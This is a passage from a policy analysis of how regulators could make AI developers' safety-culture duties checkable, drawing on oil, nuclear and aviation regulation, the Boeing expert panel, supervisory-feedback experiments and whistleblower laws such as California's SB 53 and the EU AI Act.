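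The study offers stronger evidence that questions improved than that safety did. Nobody in the sample worked on the front line, where the T-shirts were handed out. The interviewees were looking back over many years, and many had a stake in the clause or in the programmes they were describing. Some company interviewees said they would have run their culture programmes anyway. The researchers acknowledge that the excitement about culture may have drawn attention away from design and technical safety.

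They also point out that Norwegian law already contained requirements just as vague. Section 10 of the same regulations requires activities to be "prudent", and maritime rules refer to "good seamanship". These examples show that a legal duty need not always be exact. But captains and courts have had a long time to work out what good seamanship means in fog or a narrow channel, and an expert witness can testify to it. There is no comparable body of practice for what a sound safety culture does day to day. Norway's regulations normally solve this problem by pointing to recognised industry standards, and Section 24 lets a company that follows a recommended standard assume that it complies. A senior legal adviser at the regulator told Kringen that a culture requirement also needed a standard to measure against, and that none existed.

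The more difficult objection to the defence is that inspectors may not need a binding duty to question a chief executive. The clause helped them partly by making the subject respectable among engineers, which a document with no legal force might also have done. Havtil now pursues some of the same concerns under the name "framework conditions", meaning the practical limits on a company's or worker's ability to control risk. In the oil industry, the operating companies largely set these conditions and pass them on to their contractors. Havtil audited framework conditions in April 2026, and the government's instructions to it for that year make the subject a priority.

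### A policy statement that binds nobody

The NRC put in writing the position that Norway reached in practice. In its Safety Culture Policy Statement of June 2011, the agency expects anyone doing regulated nuclear work to establish and maintain a "positive safety culture". It defines this as the core values and behaviours that result when leaders and individuals together commit to putting safety ahead of competing goals. The statement lists nine traits of such a culture, including leaders who show a commitment to safety in their decisions, a questioning attitude, and a workplace where people feel free to raise concerns without fear of retaliation.

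The range of organisations covered by the NRC's statement largely explains why the agency did not make a rule. The statement applies to power reactors, hospitals that use radioactive material, industrial radiographers and firms that make safety components, and a binding text would have had to fit them all. The Commission presented its nine traits as an incomplete list and said it had not developed them for use in inspections, so they would be a weak basis for a violation notice. It also held that the organisations doing the work have primary responsibility for safety and should decide how to apply the statement to their own circumstances.

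An operator can learn much more about what the regulator values from the nine traits than a Norwegian oil company could from the word "sound". But the statement creates no duty, so no outsider can find an operator in breach of it. The regulator is at least open about this. American plants don't face verdicts like the one BP spent months contesting, which turned out to have no legal consequence.

The NRC can rely on a non-binding statement of expectations for safety culture because it has binding rules on related conduct. Nuclear plants must identify and correct conditions that threaten quality, and employers may not punish staff for raising safety concerns. When a plant breaks one of those rules, inspectors can look for a cultural cause. The AI Office has far fewer detailed rules to fall back on, so a statement of expectations alone would give it less leverage than it gives the NRC.

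### Culture as a purpose of the management system

According to Antonsen and colleagues' summary, the IAEA has advised national regulators to set a general requirement for management systems and use it to express what they expect on culture. The IAEA advised against regulating culture as a whole or writing detailed requirements for it.

The agency's own standard does this. *Leadership and Management for Safety* (2016), usually known as GSR Part 2, requires an organisation to have a management system, and requires both the system and the organisation's leaders to "foster and sustain a strong safety culture". Taken alone, that phrase is no clearer than Norway's. But senior managers must also regularly commission assessments of leadership and safety culture in their own organisation, share the results at all levels and act on them. An inspector can ask for the last assessment, its date and a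 list of the changes that followed. The standard doesn't bind nuclear operators directly, since each country decides how much of it to write into law.

Aviation has the most developed safety culture requirement. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, requires airlines and other service providers to run a safety management system under Annex 19 to the Chicago Convention. This is a documented set of procedures for finding, assessing and controlling hazards, with named people responsible. The Annex addresses culture in its requirements for the safety policy, which must reflect the organisation's commitment to safety, including the promotion of a positive safety culture. The policy must also set out how staff report hazards, which behaviour is unacceptable and when the company will not discipline someone. The accountable executive, the senior person who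 answers for the whole system, must sign it. ICAO has amended the Annex with effect from late 2026, and member states will need time to add the changes to their own rules.

An airline can tell exactly what this requirement demands, and an inspector can check compliance within minutes. But the duty on culture amounts to a few words in a signed document, which the second AI company would produce within hours. The rest of the system is more useful. If the engineer filed a hazard report about her failed test, somebody would have to take responsibility for it, assess it and record the decision, and there would be a record of who moved the limit from one to five. If she never filed the report, the system would show nothing wrong.

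This is where the Norwegian official really disagrees with the IAEA's advice. Norway already required its oil companies to have management systems, and the official proposed a culture clause because good systems can collapse when people stop respecting them. A management-system duty can't address that problem directly, but it leaves enough of a record for a regulator to notice some of the collapses, as Havtil did when it noticed that COSL's crews were not following procedures. Accepting that limit in exchange for the record seems worthwhile for a regulator that may one day have to defend a sanction.

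### A duty to assess

The Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission's REGDOC-2.1.2, *Safety Culture* (2018), has separate requirements for fostering a safety culture and assessing one. Operators of major nuclear facilities must document their commitment to fostering safety culture, which is not very demanding. Operators of nuclear power plants must also assess their safety culture comprehensively and systematically at least every five years. The document becomes binding when the Commission makes it part of the basis of an operator's licence, so a missed assessment would be a licensing matter.

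California went into more detail in its process safety rule for oil refineries, which took effect in October 2017, five years after a serious fire at Chevron's refinery in Richmond. A refinery must assess its process safety culture and write a report at least every five years. The rule names several subjects that the assessment has to cover:

- how well the programme for reporting hazards works, and how the employer responds to the reports;
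- whether incentive schemes discourage people from reporting hazards;
- whether safety comes first when a process goes wrong or an emergency begins.

Employee representatives take part in the assessment. The employer must turn the findings into corrective actions with a deadline, check about halfway through the cycle whether the actions worked, and have the refinery manager or a delegate sign the documents.

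A refinery manager can schedule all of these tasks. An inspector can find a breach if the report is late, if it omits the incentive schemes or if a promised action never happened. The inspector doesn't have to decide whether the culture is good, which Norway's regulator was unable to do. The rule also avoids a problem in METR's sample framework, under which honest but unwelcome survey answers would put a company in breach. A refinery whose workers say they are afraid to report hazards has still complied with the duty to assess, and is in breach only if it then does nothing.

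The weakness is that a company assesses itself. The second AI company could choose a friendly consultant, ask bland questions and receive a favourable report on its openness. A list of compulsory subjects makes this somewhat harder, though a determined company can still comply fully without learning anything. If the report has to cover incentives, for example, the company must either discuss the tester who objected to a launch and lost her place on the next project, or leave her out and risk an employee representative mentioning it.

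### Where Measure 8.3 falls

Measure 8.3 is worded much like Norway's clause. The first sets a duty to promote a "healthy" risk culture, the second a duty to encourage a "sound" safety culture, and both leave a company to decide what the adjective means. The voluntary Code is closer to the NRC's statement in legal force, although a signatory still has more to lose than a nuclear operator who ignores the nine traits.

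The Code avoids one mistake Norway made. Its examples of a healthy culture start with leaders, so a company that responded with a course for testers would struggle to claim it had understood the text. But the examples are optional, and some are much easier to carry out than others. A company can cheaply buy a presentation, an annual notice and a staff survey from a consultant, while changing who decides the head of safety's bonus is harder. If AI companies behave as the oil companies did after 2002, they will put most of their early effort into the cheap items.

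The Code contains fragments of the other wordings. Measures 8.1 and 8.2, on responsibilities and resources, resemble parts of a management system and are easier to check than Measure 8.3 for the same reason that Annex 19 is easier to check than Norway's Section 15. The survey example goes part of the way towards a duty to assess, but it lacks a date, compulsory subjects and an obligation to act on what staff say. Norway's experience suggests that the AI Office would do well to use Measure 8.3 as grounds for questioning chief executives and to base any adverse finding on something more definite.

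California doesn't require AI developers to do anything like the refinery assessment. But if a developer copied the refinery rule, including its dates and list of subjects, into the safety framework it publishes under SB 53, the state could hold the developer to those dates and subjects.

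## Turning tone at the top into acts that can be checked

An inspector can learn more about tone at the top from leaders' decisions than from how they present their company's Framework. A chief executive who puts safety first will eventually have to give up money, time or computing power for it, and such decisions usually leave a record.

The table lists six decisions leaders make that show staff how much safety matters. For each, it gives a record an inspector could request and a way a company could fake it.

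| What leaders decide | Record to request | How a company could fake it |
|---|---|---|
| Who answers for safety | The appointment document, with proof that this person controls staff, money and computing power | Give someone a grand title and let the chief executive overrule them by phone |
| What reaches the board | Board papers and minutes, with the test logs behind them | Report only final results, so that a pass on the fifth attempt looks like any other pass |
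| How to split budgets and computing power | What the safety teams asked for and what they got, with usage logs from the chips for the weeks before a launch | Relabel ordinary product testing as safety work |
| What pay rewards | The bonus formula, the sums executives received, and the later pay of people who delayed a launch | Set safety targets that nobody can miss, such as finishing a course |
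| Who can delay a launch | The written rule, and every occasion when someone used it or tried to | Give the power to someone who would never dare use it |
| What to do when safety and schedule conflict | Test results, messages and approvals for the most recent conflicts | Present a delay that had other causes as a safety delay |

The fakes in the last row work only if the company chooses the example. An inspector could instead take the dates of the last ten launches, look for safety tests that failed in the two weeks before each one, and ask what happened next. At the second AI company, this would probably turn up the raised limit within an afternoon, but it would miss a failed result that the engineer never saved.

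Records kept for other purposes are harder to fake than documents written for the regulator. For example, the software that schedules jobs on a company's chips logs which jobs ran and which had to wait, regardless of how much the company budgeted for safety. If safety tests waited four days in launch week while product demonstrations ran immediately, the log will show it, and staff will have noticed.

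### The executive who signs

US aviation law makes one senior person at each company accountable for safety. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) adopted its rule on safety management systems, 14 CFR Part 5, for airlines in 2015. In 2024 it extended the rule to charter operators, air tour companies and aircraft manufacturers. Existing manufacturers have until 28 May 2027 to implement their systems.

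The FAA's current text, *Safety Management Systems* (2025), requires each company to identify an accountable executive who has final authority over the operations its certificate covers, controls the money and staff for them, and keeps ultimate responsibility for their safety performance. A head of safety who has to ask someone else for more staff would not qualify. The executive must make sure the safety management system works, sign the safety policy, communicate it throughout the company, regularly review the policy and the company's safety performance, and order action when performance falls short. When the FAA published the 2024 changes in *Safety Management Systems* (2024), it added that a company cannot give this role to a contractor.

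The signature proves that a particular person approved the policy. Together with the appointment, it makes it hard for that person to claim later that somebody else was in charge or held the budget. It doesn't show that the executive has read any hazard reports. The rule doesn't define "regularly", so an executive could skim a summary once a year and argue that this was enough.

Other parts of the rule produce better evidence. A company must state which levels of management may accept a safety risk and explain to staff why it introduces or changes a safety procedure. It must keep the results of its safety monitoring for at least five years. Manufacturers that hold both the design and production certificates for a product must also send the FAA a summary of confidential employee reports every six months. Under similar rules, someone at the second AI company with the authority to accept the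 risk would have had to approve the new limit, and the engineer would have received an explanation.

The rule also requires companies to put their tone in writing. Their safety policy must include a code of ethics stating that safety is the organisation's "highest priority", words that Congress had prescribed for manufacturers. A business aviation association objected that a company's highest priority is to stay in business by maximising profit, balanced against appropriate control of risk. Other industry groups worried that the sentence would create a new standard of care. The FAA replied that it created no new standard of care or performance requirement, only an expectation that companies would put safety ahead of other concerns when running their systems. An inspector can therefore cite a company for leaving the sentence out, but would have to rely on another rule if the company included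 it and then ignored it.

At most AI companies, the chief executive would meet the FAA's definition of an accountable executive, since few others control staff, money and computing power together. This role would complement the independent risk officer in Measure 8.1 of the Code, who has no sales target to meet and can object to a launch. If the objection turns out to be right, the accountable executive can't blame a lack of resources.

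### What the panel found at Boeing

Boeing had most of the documents that the 2024 amendments later required. After two 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, its board set up a permanent safety committee and moved all engineers under the chief engineer. The company opened a confidential reporting portal called Speak Up and later appointed a chief aerospace safety officer. In a 2015 settlement with the FAA, Boeing had pledged to set up a safety management system in its airliner division, and the agency accepted that system in 2020.

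Congress ordered an outside review that year, and the FAA convened a panel of experts in March 2023. Its members came from NASA, the FAA, airlines, unions and other aerospace companies. Over the next year they read more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents, analysed seven surveys by the company and two of its unions, and held over 250 interviews of at least an hour each with Boeing and FAA staff. The Boeing interviewees ranged from line workers to a board member. The FAA's *Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review Report*, published in February 2024, contains 27 findings and 53 recommendations. Under Boeing's ODA, more than 1,000 people at the company carry out certification work on the FAA's behalf.

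The panel observed a "disconnect" between senior management and the rest of the organisation on safety culture. Boeing's written procedures followed the international framework, but many employees could not explain what the safety management system was for. Employees doubted that the Speak Up reporting system was anonymous and preferred to tell their managers, who did not consistently enter the concerns into the system. A manager who set someone's pay might also investigate that person's report. Boeing had introduced a set of habits called "Seek, Speak & Listen", and the panel saw attention to speaking but little or none to seeking and listening.

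Several of the panel's findings about Boeing match rows of the table. In 2022 product safety made up a third of an operational score that counted for 15% of executives' annual bonuses. By the panel's calculation, it accounted for about 4% of the final award. To receive long-term awards, executives had to complete training in the safety management system, a target that almost no one would miss. Boeing also had detailed procedures for using the system to judge product safety decisions, but none for working out which business decisions affected safety. An AI company could easily have the same gap, with careful rules for testing a model but none for deciding whether to announce its launch date before the tests begin.

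The panel asked Boeing for measurements showing whether its efforts to protect the independence of its certification staff had worked. Boeing supplied none, and members concluded that the company was not actively monitoring the results. This kind of finding is useful to a regulator because it depends on whether the company had the figures, not on anyone's impression of the mood at Boeing.

The evidence for the gap between leaders and staff is weaker. The panel relied mainly on qualitative methods and often wrote "many" or "some" instead of giving counts. Non-disclosure agreements kept Boeing's proprietary documents out of the report, so outsiders can't recheck them. Some interviewees said Boeing's lawyers had briefed them beforehand, which probably made them more guarded, if it had any effect. The panel also thought Boeing had to demonstrate its commitment to safety. That is reasonable in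 a review ordered by Congress, but a regulator seeking a fine would usually have to prove its case.

According to ABC 17 News' *Aviation safety panel finds Boeing culture included safety 'gaps,' fear of retaliation*, Boeing said it would learn from the findings and there was more work to do. Its statement quoted the chief executive, Dave Calhoun, urging all staff "to use their voices to speak up". This did not address the panel's complaint, which was mostly about what happened after people spoke up.

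### Whether leaders' behaviour changes anything

An inspector has little reason to collect these records unless leaders' behaviour affects how staff work. Much of the research shows only that the two are correlated. *How is safety climate formed* (He, Wang and Payne, 2019) combined 136 studies and found that interactions between people at work had the strongest links with safety climate, followed by the organisation's general climate and its leadership. But workers in a safe workplace may think better of their bosses because it is safe, so experiments are more informative.

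The psychologist Dov Zohar ran the best-known experiments on supervisors' safety practices. In the one described in *Modifying supervisory practices to improve subunit safety* (Zohar, 2002), supervisors at one company received weekly feedback on how often they discussed safety with their workers, based on interviews with those workers. The supervisors' own managers saw the same figures and told them that safety was a high priority. Zohar and Luria (2003) summarise the results in *The Use of Supervisory Practices as Leverage to Improve Safety Behavior*. The share of conversations that dealt with safety rose from 9% to 58%. Minor injuries fell significantly and safety climate improved in the 18 groups whose supervisors got feedback, while nothing changed in 18 control groups.

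Zohar and Luria then brought senior managers into the programme at three companies. One was an oil refinery with 121 workers and 13 supervisors, where they compared results with the refinery's own record from the two months before the programme. In the refining section, the share of conversations about safety rose from about 35% to 50% during the three-month programme, then to about 70% over the next four months. The researchers took the continued rise as a sign that managers had changed what they expected of supervisors. The refinery had no control group, so other causes are hard to rule out.

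Zohar and Polachek (2014) report the most rigorous of the three studies in *Discourse-Based Intervention for Modifying Supervisory Communication as Leverage for Safety Climate*. They studied 26 teams at a heavy manufacturing company and randomly assigned 13 supervisors to receive feedback. Students phoned workers at random times and asked what had seemed important to the supervisor in their last conversation. Each supervisor in the feedback group then had two private sessions of 30 to 45 minutes, six weeks apart, to review the results and set goals. The table shows average scores before and after.

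| Measure | Feedback teams | Control teams |
|---|---|---|
| Safety climate (1 to 5) | 3.32 to 3.93 | 3.19 to 3.29 |
| Workers' own rating of their safety behaviour (1 to 5) | 2.81 to 3.20 | 2.75 to 2.93 |
| Safety audit (1 to 10) | 6.01 to 7.79 | 6.23 to 6.09 |

Climate improved by roughly 0.7 standard deviations more in the feedback teams, which is a large difference for about an hour and a half of conversation. Adding feedback to the statistical model explained a further 15% of the variation in climate and 8% in safety behaviour. The audit result is the most convincing, because two outside consultants scored it without knowing which teams had received feedback.

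However, the study covered only one company and took its final measurements within about two months of the programme's end. One supervisor who was about to retire refused to take part, so the researchers moved his team to the control group, which slightly weakened the random assignment. Some published averages for messages about teamwork are below 1 on a scale that is described as starting at 1, so at least those figures contain an error or an unexplained change of scale.

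All three experiments also worked through front-line supervisors, not chief executives. Bronkhorst, Tummers and Steijn (2018), in *Improving safety climate and behavior through a multifaceted intervention*, point out the same limitation in the few other experiments on safety climate. At an AI company, this research applies most directly to the engineer's own manager. It only indirectly supports the idea that a chief executive's conduct shapes the culture, although Zohar's first two programmes relied on more senior managers to back the change.

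Across workplace safety research, such programmes appear to have smaller effects. Dyreborg, Lipscomb and colleagues (2022), in *Safety interventions for the prevention of accidents at work*, reviewed 100 studies published up to 2015 and found modest, short-term effects from programmes that tried to improve safety climate through feedback or leadership training. Engineering controls, such as guards on machines, prevented more injuries, particularly when they worked without anyone having to decide to use them. An AI company could build a similar control into its release software, which would block the release of a model that had failed a safety test until a named executive entered a reason. Someone could still get around the block by raising the test's limit, but the software would log who did it and when.

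### Changing the structure first

The Australian sociologist Andrew Hopkins has written books about several industrial disasters, including the 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery and the 2010 Deepwater Horizon blowout. In *Organising for Safety* (2019), he argues that structure creates culture, so leaders who want a safer company should start with who reports to whom and what bonuses reward, instead of trying to persuade staff to care more. His main example is BP, where engineers had answered to business unit managers with profit targets to meet. After Deepwater Horizon, BP set up a central safety function whose staff worked alongside the business units but reported up their own line, so an engineer could refuse a manager's request without worrying that the same manager would write her appraisal.

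Hopkins expects attitudes to follow practice, since people who have to work safely every day tend to come to value safety. This fits Schein's account, in which a group's deepest assumptions grow out of what has worked before. Starting with practice also suits a regulator, who can order a company to change a reporting line and check a month later that it has done so.

Boeing's experience gives the argument some support. The panel found that reorganising the certification staff had reduced the opportunities for interference and retaliation. Those that remained lay mainly in salaries and in the ranking that decided who would be furloughed, which are the incentives Hopkins would want to change. But some engineers had little or no contact with their new supervisors and still reported to the old ones. An inspector checking whether a reporting line exists should therefore ask the people at the bottom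 of it whom they spoke to last week.

If the second AI company followed Hopkins's advice, the manager who has to deliver the launch would no longer decide the engineer's appraisal and bonus. The manager might still think that four slips in a hundred are trivial, but the engineer would have less to lose by reporting them. The company would still need someone above both of them who was willing to delay a launch.

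### What departing staff can prove

In 2026, people who had worked on safety at Anthropic and OpenAI publicly criticised the companies' leaders. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (September 2026) reported that Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, had resigned. He warned that AI could cause human extinction and said that neither company was acting responsibly. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10% but considered current models low-risk. He was giving a personal estimate, not replying for the company, and it does not settle whether Coxon was right about the leadership.

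By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also resigned. He called the company's culture "broken", according to *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (Digital Market Reports, October 2026). OpenAI said it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when needed. In November, Axios reported that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic doubted whether their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back.

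This testimony alone doesn't prove that either company has an unhealthy risk culture. People who resign in protest are not a random sample of staff, and "broken" is a conclusion the company can simply reject. But these people gave up well-paid jobs to speak out, and someone in Robinson's position would have known what the safety reports said before their final edit. The silence of those who stayed is weak evidence against him, especially since OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers that same October.

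The testimony is most useful for working out which records an inspector should request. Given Robinson's old job, these include drafts of the safety reports with executives' comments. The companies' replies are just as helpful. If OpenAI slows down when needed, it should be able to list the launches it has slowed, with the planned and actual dates, the safety finding behind each delay and the name of the person who decided. Several entries would count against Robinson's description, while an empty list would be hard to reconcile with the company's reply.

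### Five requests for one indicator

The same approach works on the vaguest indicator in Measure 8.3, which is that leaders clearly communicate the Framework to staff. The AI Office could turn it into five requests. The numbers in the table are illustrative, and a regulator would need some experience of real companies to set them.

| Request | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|
| The chief executive's last three messages to staff about the Framework, with dates and recipients | At least one explains what happens when a model fails a test, and all three went to product and sales staff too | They say that safety matters, or only the safety team received them |
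| The questions staff asked about those messages, and the answers | Staff asked some awkward questions and a senior leader answered them | Nobody had a way to ask, or the hard questions went unanswered |
| Short interviews with ten people whom the inspector chooses from research, testing and product teams | Eight can say whom to tell about a failed test and who may approve a launch | Fewer can, or they all recite the same sentence |
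| Leaders' messages about the last safety test that failed within two weeks of a launch | A leader applied the limit, or approved an exception in writing before the launch and gave reasons | Leaders pressed for the launch and nobody recorded a reason for going ahead |
| What leaders told staff after the last change to a safety limit | Staff heard within ten days what had changed and why | Staff found out by chance, or never |

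A single failure on this indicator would give the AI Office a specific reason to ask for more information, starting with the record of key decisions that signatories keep under Measure 10.1. It would not put a company in breach, because the indicator is only an example in a voluntary code.

The second AI company could pass the first two requests within a month by hiring a speechwriter and holding a staff meeting. The interviews would be harder to prepare for, although Boeing's legal briefings suggest that companies will try. The company would fail the last two requests on its existing records, because its chief executive has already asked in writing whether a failed test was really a blocker, and nobody told the testers why the limit changed. After one such inspection, however, he might start asking such questions by phone. The inspector would then have to ask the people he called, and they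 would need to feel safe enough to answer.

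## Empowering staff to object and protecting those who do

Companies often promise to "empower" staff to raise safety concerns. The word can refer to at least four different powers, and the engineer with the failed test might have only some of them.

1. She can report inside the company, to her manager, the head of safety or an anonymous channel.
2. She can report outside it, to a regulator or another public authority.
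3. She can have her objection answered in writing, with reasons, by someone able to act on it.
4. She can stop work, which in her case means holding up the launch until somebody senior overrules her openly.

AI rules grant the first two, with many conditions, and part of the third. California requires the largest developers to send monthly updates to staff who use an anonymous channel, though the updates need not give reasons. EU law entitles a whistleblower to be told, normally within three months, what the company is doing about her report and why. Under either law, someone who reports a concern two days before a launch could hear nothing until after it.

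No AI rule grants the fourth power, the authority to stop work. This power is common on oil rigs, where US offshore rules have since 2013 let everyone on board stop work that poses an imminent danger. Norwegian law gives a similar power to safety delegates elected by workers. Stop-work authority suits dangers that people can see, such as a container swinging over a deck. People can more easily disagree about the danger when a model fails a toxic-gas test four times in a hundred, and an AI company would reasonably worry about giving hundreds of employees a veto. A weaker version would still help. Software that blocks a model's release after a failed test could also block it until an executive answers a tester's objection.

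### What nuclear power learned at Millstone

The US rule against retaliation in nuclear power, 10 CFR 50.7, bars plant operators and their contractors from punishing an employee for telling the employer or the NRC about a possible violation. It also protects an employee who refuses to take part in an unlawful practice after telling the employer what is wrong with it. This protection is a limited form of the fourth power. Punishment includes dismissal and any change to pay or working conditions.

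The employee has 180 days to complain to the Department of Labor, which can order her employer to reinstate her with back pay. The NRC can separately investigate, fine the operator or act against its licence, even if the employee has settled her own case. The rule still allows the employer to discipline her on other grounds, so most disputes are about the employer's real reason.

A ban on retaliation was not enough at Millstone, a three-reactor plant in Connecticut. In 1992, engineer George Galatis noticed that the plant was moving all of Unit 1's fuel into the storage pool at refuelling, sooner after shutdown than the safety analysis allowed. He pressed the owner, Northeast Utilities, for about two years before taking the matter to the NRC, whose staff had already known of the practice. By the spring of 1996, all three reactors were shut down, and the plant had serious engineering problems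 as well as unhappy staff. That autumn, an NRC review group reported that the plant had been intolerant of dissenting views for years.

In October 1996 the NRC ordered the company to write a plan for handling employees' safety concerns and to pay for an independent organisation to oversee it. The company chose Little Harbor Consultants, subject to the NRC's approval. The consultants interviewed staff, tracked how managers dealt with individual concerns and reported to the NRC as well as the company.

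In August 1997, while the consultants were watching, Millstone dismissed two contractors who had raised concerns about its work on valves. Senior managers later accepted that they had mishandled the case. They set up a board of executives to review proposed disciplinary action for signs of retaliation before it took effect. This board may be the most useful thing an AI company could copy from Millstone, because it catches a bad dismissal in time to cancel it. The NRC allowed Unit 3 to restart in 1998 and lifted the oversight order in 1999.

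The NRC had meanwhile published a policy statement on the "safety-conscious work environment", in which staff raise safety concerns without fear of retaliation. The statement also expects managers to review concerns promptly, give them suitable priority and tell the person who raised them what happened. This resembles the feedback that EU law requires, but it is only an expectation. The NRC can punish a plant for firing someone who raises a concern, but would find it much harder to punish one for ignoring the concern.

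### Aviation and the person who confesses

Aviation reporting programmes address a different fear, that a report will expose the reporter's own mistake. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain on its approach to Washington's Dulles airport, killing all 92 people aboard. A United crew had narrowly missed the same high ground a few weeks earlier, after a similar misunderstanding about when to descend. The crew told United, which warned its pilots, but the warning never reached TWA.

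The FAA set up a national reporting programme the next year. Pilots were wary of confessing to the agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA, which has no power over them, took over the reports in 1976. NASA removes names before it shares anything. The programme has received more than two million reports, recently about 100,000 a year. An AI regulator that wanted candid reports might have to let another body collect them.

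If a pilot reports an inadvertent violation to NASA within ten days, the FAA may still find that she broke a rule, but it will not fine her or suspend her licence. This protection does not cover accidents, crimes, a lack of competence, or pilots whom the FAA has found in violation within the past five years. Many US airlines also run reporting programmes in which a committee from the company, the FAA and usually the union reviews each report. These programmes also exclude deliberate disregard for safety.

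The European Union wrote the same idea into Regulation 376/2014. Under its definition of just culture, an organisation does not punish people for actions or decisions "commensurate with their experience and training", but it does not tolerate gross negligence, wilful violations or destructive acts. Airline staff must report certain occurrences within 72 hours and may report others voluntarily. Each company must also adopt internal rules on how it will apply just culture, after consulting staff representatives. An inspector can ask for those rules and compare them with what happened to the last ten people who reported a mistake. National criminal law still applies, so a pilot could still be prosecuted for a mistake her employer would not punish.

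Whistleblower laws do much less for people who report their own mistakes. Suppose the engineer discovers that she has been running the toxic-gas test with the wrong settings for a month, so every pass in that time is worthless. She needs to know that admitting it won't end her career. AI laws give her some protection if her mistake also reveals a breach or a catastrophic danger, but none of them requires her employer to adopt a just culture.

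### The law for AI staff

Since January 2026, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) has barred developers of the AI models trained with the most computing power from retaliating against a "covered employee" for certain disclosures, or using a contract to prevent them. The ban on such contracts addresses a real practice. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch's *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (2026) recounts how the OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo put nearly $2 million of equity at risk in 2024 by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

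SB 53 defines a covered employee as one responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* suggests that this probably includes most people whose work relates to safety, though a court may have to settle the question. The definition excludes contractors, whom AI companies often hire to attack their models in search of weaknesses. A California State Assembly analysis lists their removal among the changes to the bill. One disappointed critic said in San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that legislators had "winnowed" the protection down to certain people and certain threats.

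The engineer is almost certainly covered, and could report two kinds of concern. The first is a specific and substantial danger to the public from a "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage. The incident must also involve one of a few listed causes, such as expert-level help with a chemical weapon. She would have to judge whether four answers about a toxic gas could plausibly lead to such an incident. The Institute for Law & AI points out that the wording suggests a risk of 49 deaths would not be enough.

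The other kind of concern, a breach of SB 53 itself, would be much easier for her to report. If her company is a large developer whose published framework sets a limit of one in a hundred, and it launches at four in a hundred, she can report that it broke its own framework without estimating how many people might die. Staff outside safety can report such a breach too, under California's general whistleblower law. Publishing exact limits therefore gives employees more that they can safely report, which is another reason for a company's lawyers to prefer vague limits.

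She also has to tell someone listed in the text on Counsel Stack: the state Attorney General, a federal authority, someone with authority over her, or another covered employee with the power to investigate or correct the problem. The list does not include journalists or outside evaluators.

SB 53 requires large developers to run the anonymous internal channel. It also requires quarterly reports to directors, which appear in METR's sample framework too, according to Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*. Developers must also give staff yearly notices that they must acknowledge, according to Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025). An employee may use the channel if she believes in good faith that there is a danger, but the ban on retaliation requires "reasonable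 cause" for the belief. Someone who is sincere but mistaken could therefore use the channel properly and lose her protection if her name came out.

If a company punishes an employee who made a report, she has to show that the report contributed to its decision. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same without the report. This rule is generous to employees, who rarely have access to their managers' messages. Her lawsuit for damages is a greater threat to the company than the public penalty, which is at most $10,000 per violation, or about ten minutes of revenue for a company that takes in $500 million a year.

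Devin Kim's lawsuit against xAI shows what staff faced before SB 53. Kim, a former engineer there, says that co-founder Jimmy Ba fired him in September 2025, just before he was due to present on AI safety to the company's leaders. He is suing under older, general California law, which protects employees who report illegality but not those who report only danger. That probably explains the suit's awkward argument. According to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026), it argues that neglecting safety "virtually guaranteed that the Company would commit unlawful acts", ranging from discrimination to spreading weapons of mass destruction. xAI did not immediately respond to a request for comment.

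From 2 August 2026, Article 87 of the EU AI Act extends the 2019 Whistleblower Directive to reports of breaches of the Act. The Directive covers far more people than SB 53, including contractors, job applicants, and colleagues or relatives who might suffer because of a report. The whistleblower must have had reasonable grounds to believe that the information was true. She need only show that she made a report and then suffered harm, and the employer must prove that it acted for other, justified reasons.

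The Directive has no death threshold, but it covers only breaches of law, not dangers as such. This limit matters less for the largest models. Article 55 requires their providers to assess and mitigate systemic risk, so a serious unmitigated danger will often also be a breach.

The AI Office has run an encrypted, anonymous reporting tool since November 2025. An engineer in San Francisco could use it, but she might have no protection under either European or California law. European employment protection is unlikely to stop a dismissal in California, and SB 53's list of recipients doesn't include a foreign regulator. Measure 8.3 might add some protection here, since its example of non-retaliation covers information given to "competent authorities" and the AI Office is plainly one of them.

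Federal protection for US AI staff remains a proposal. Three Republican and three Democratic senators introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in May 2025. In June 2026, two of them, Chuck Grassley and Chris Coons, offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. The proposal would protect staff who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if the danger is legal and threatens fewer than 50 people. Sayidali and colleagues argue that this standard isn't radical, because federal employees have had it for decades.

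Workers would complain first to the Labor Department. Legisletter's *S. 1792* notes that the bill takes its procedure and burdens of proof from the existing law for airline staff. Those who win could get their jobs back with double their lost wages, according to Princeton CITP's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*, and employers could not make workers sign these rights away.

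| Law | Who has protection | For which concerns | Who must prove what |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | Danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 | The worker shows that the report contributed to the punishment; the company must show it would have acted anyway |
| California's general law | All employees | Suspected breaches of law, including SB 53 | The same |
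| EU Directive and Article 87 | Employees, contractors, applicants and some people close to them | Suspected breaches of the AI Act | The worker shows a report and later harm; the company must prove other justified grounds |
| Proposed federal act | Employees, and contractors too in the defence bill version | Substantial and specific dangers, or breaches of law | Much the same as in California |

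### The OpenAI dismissals

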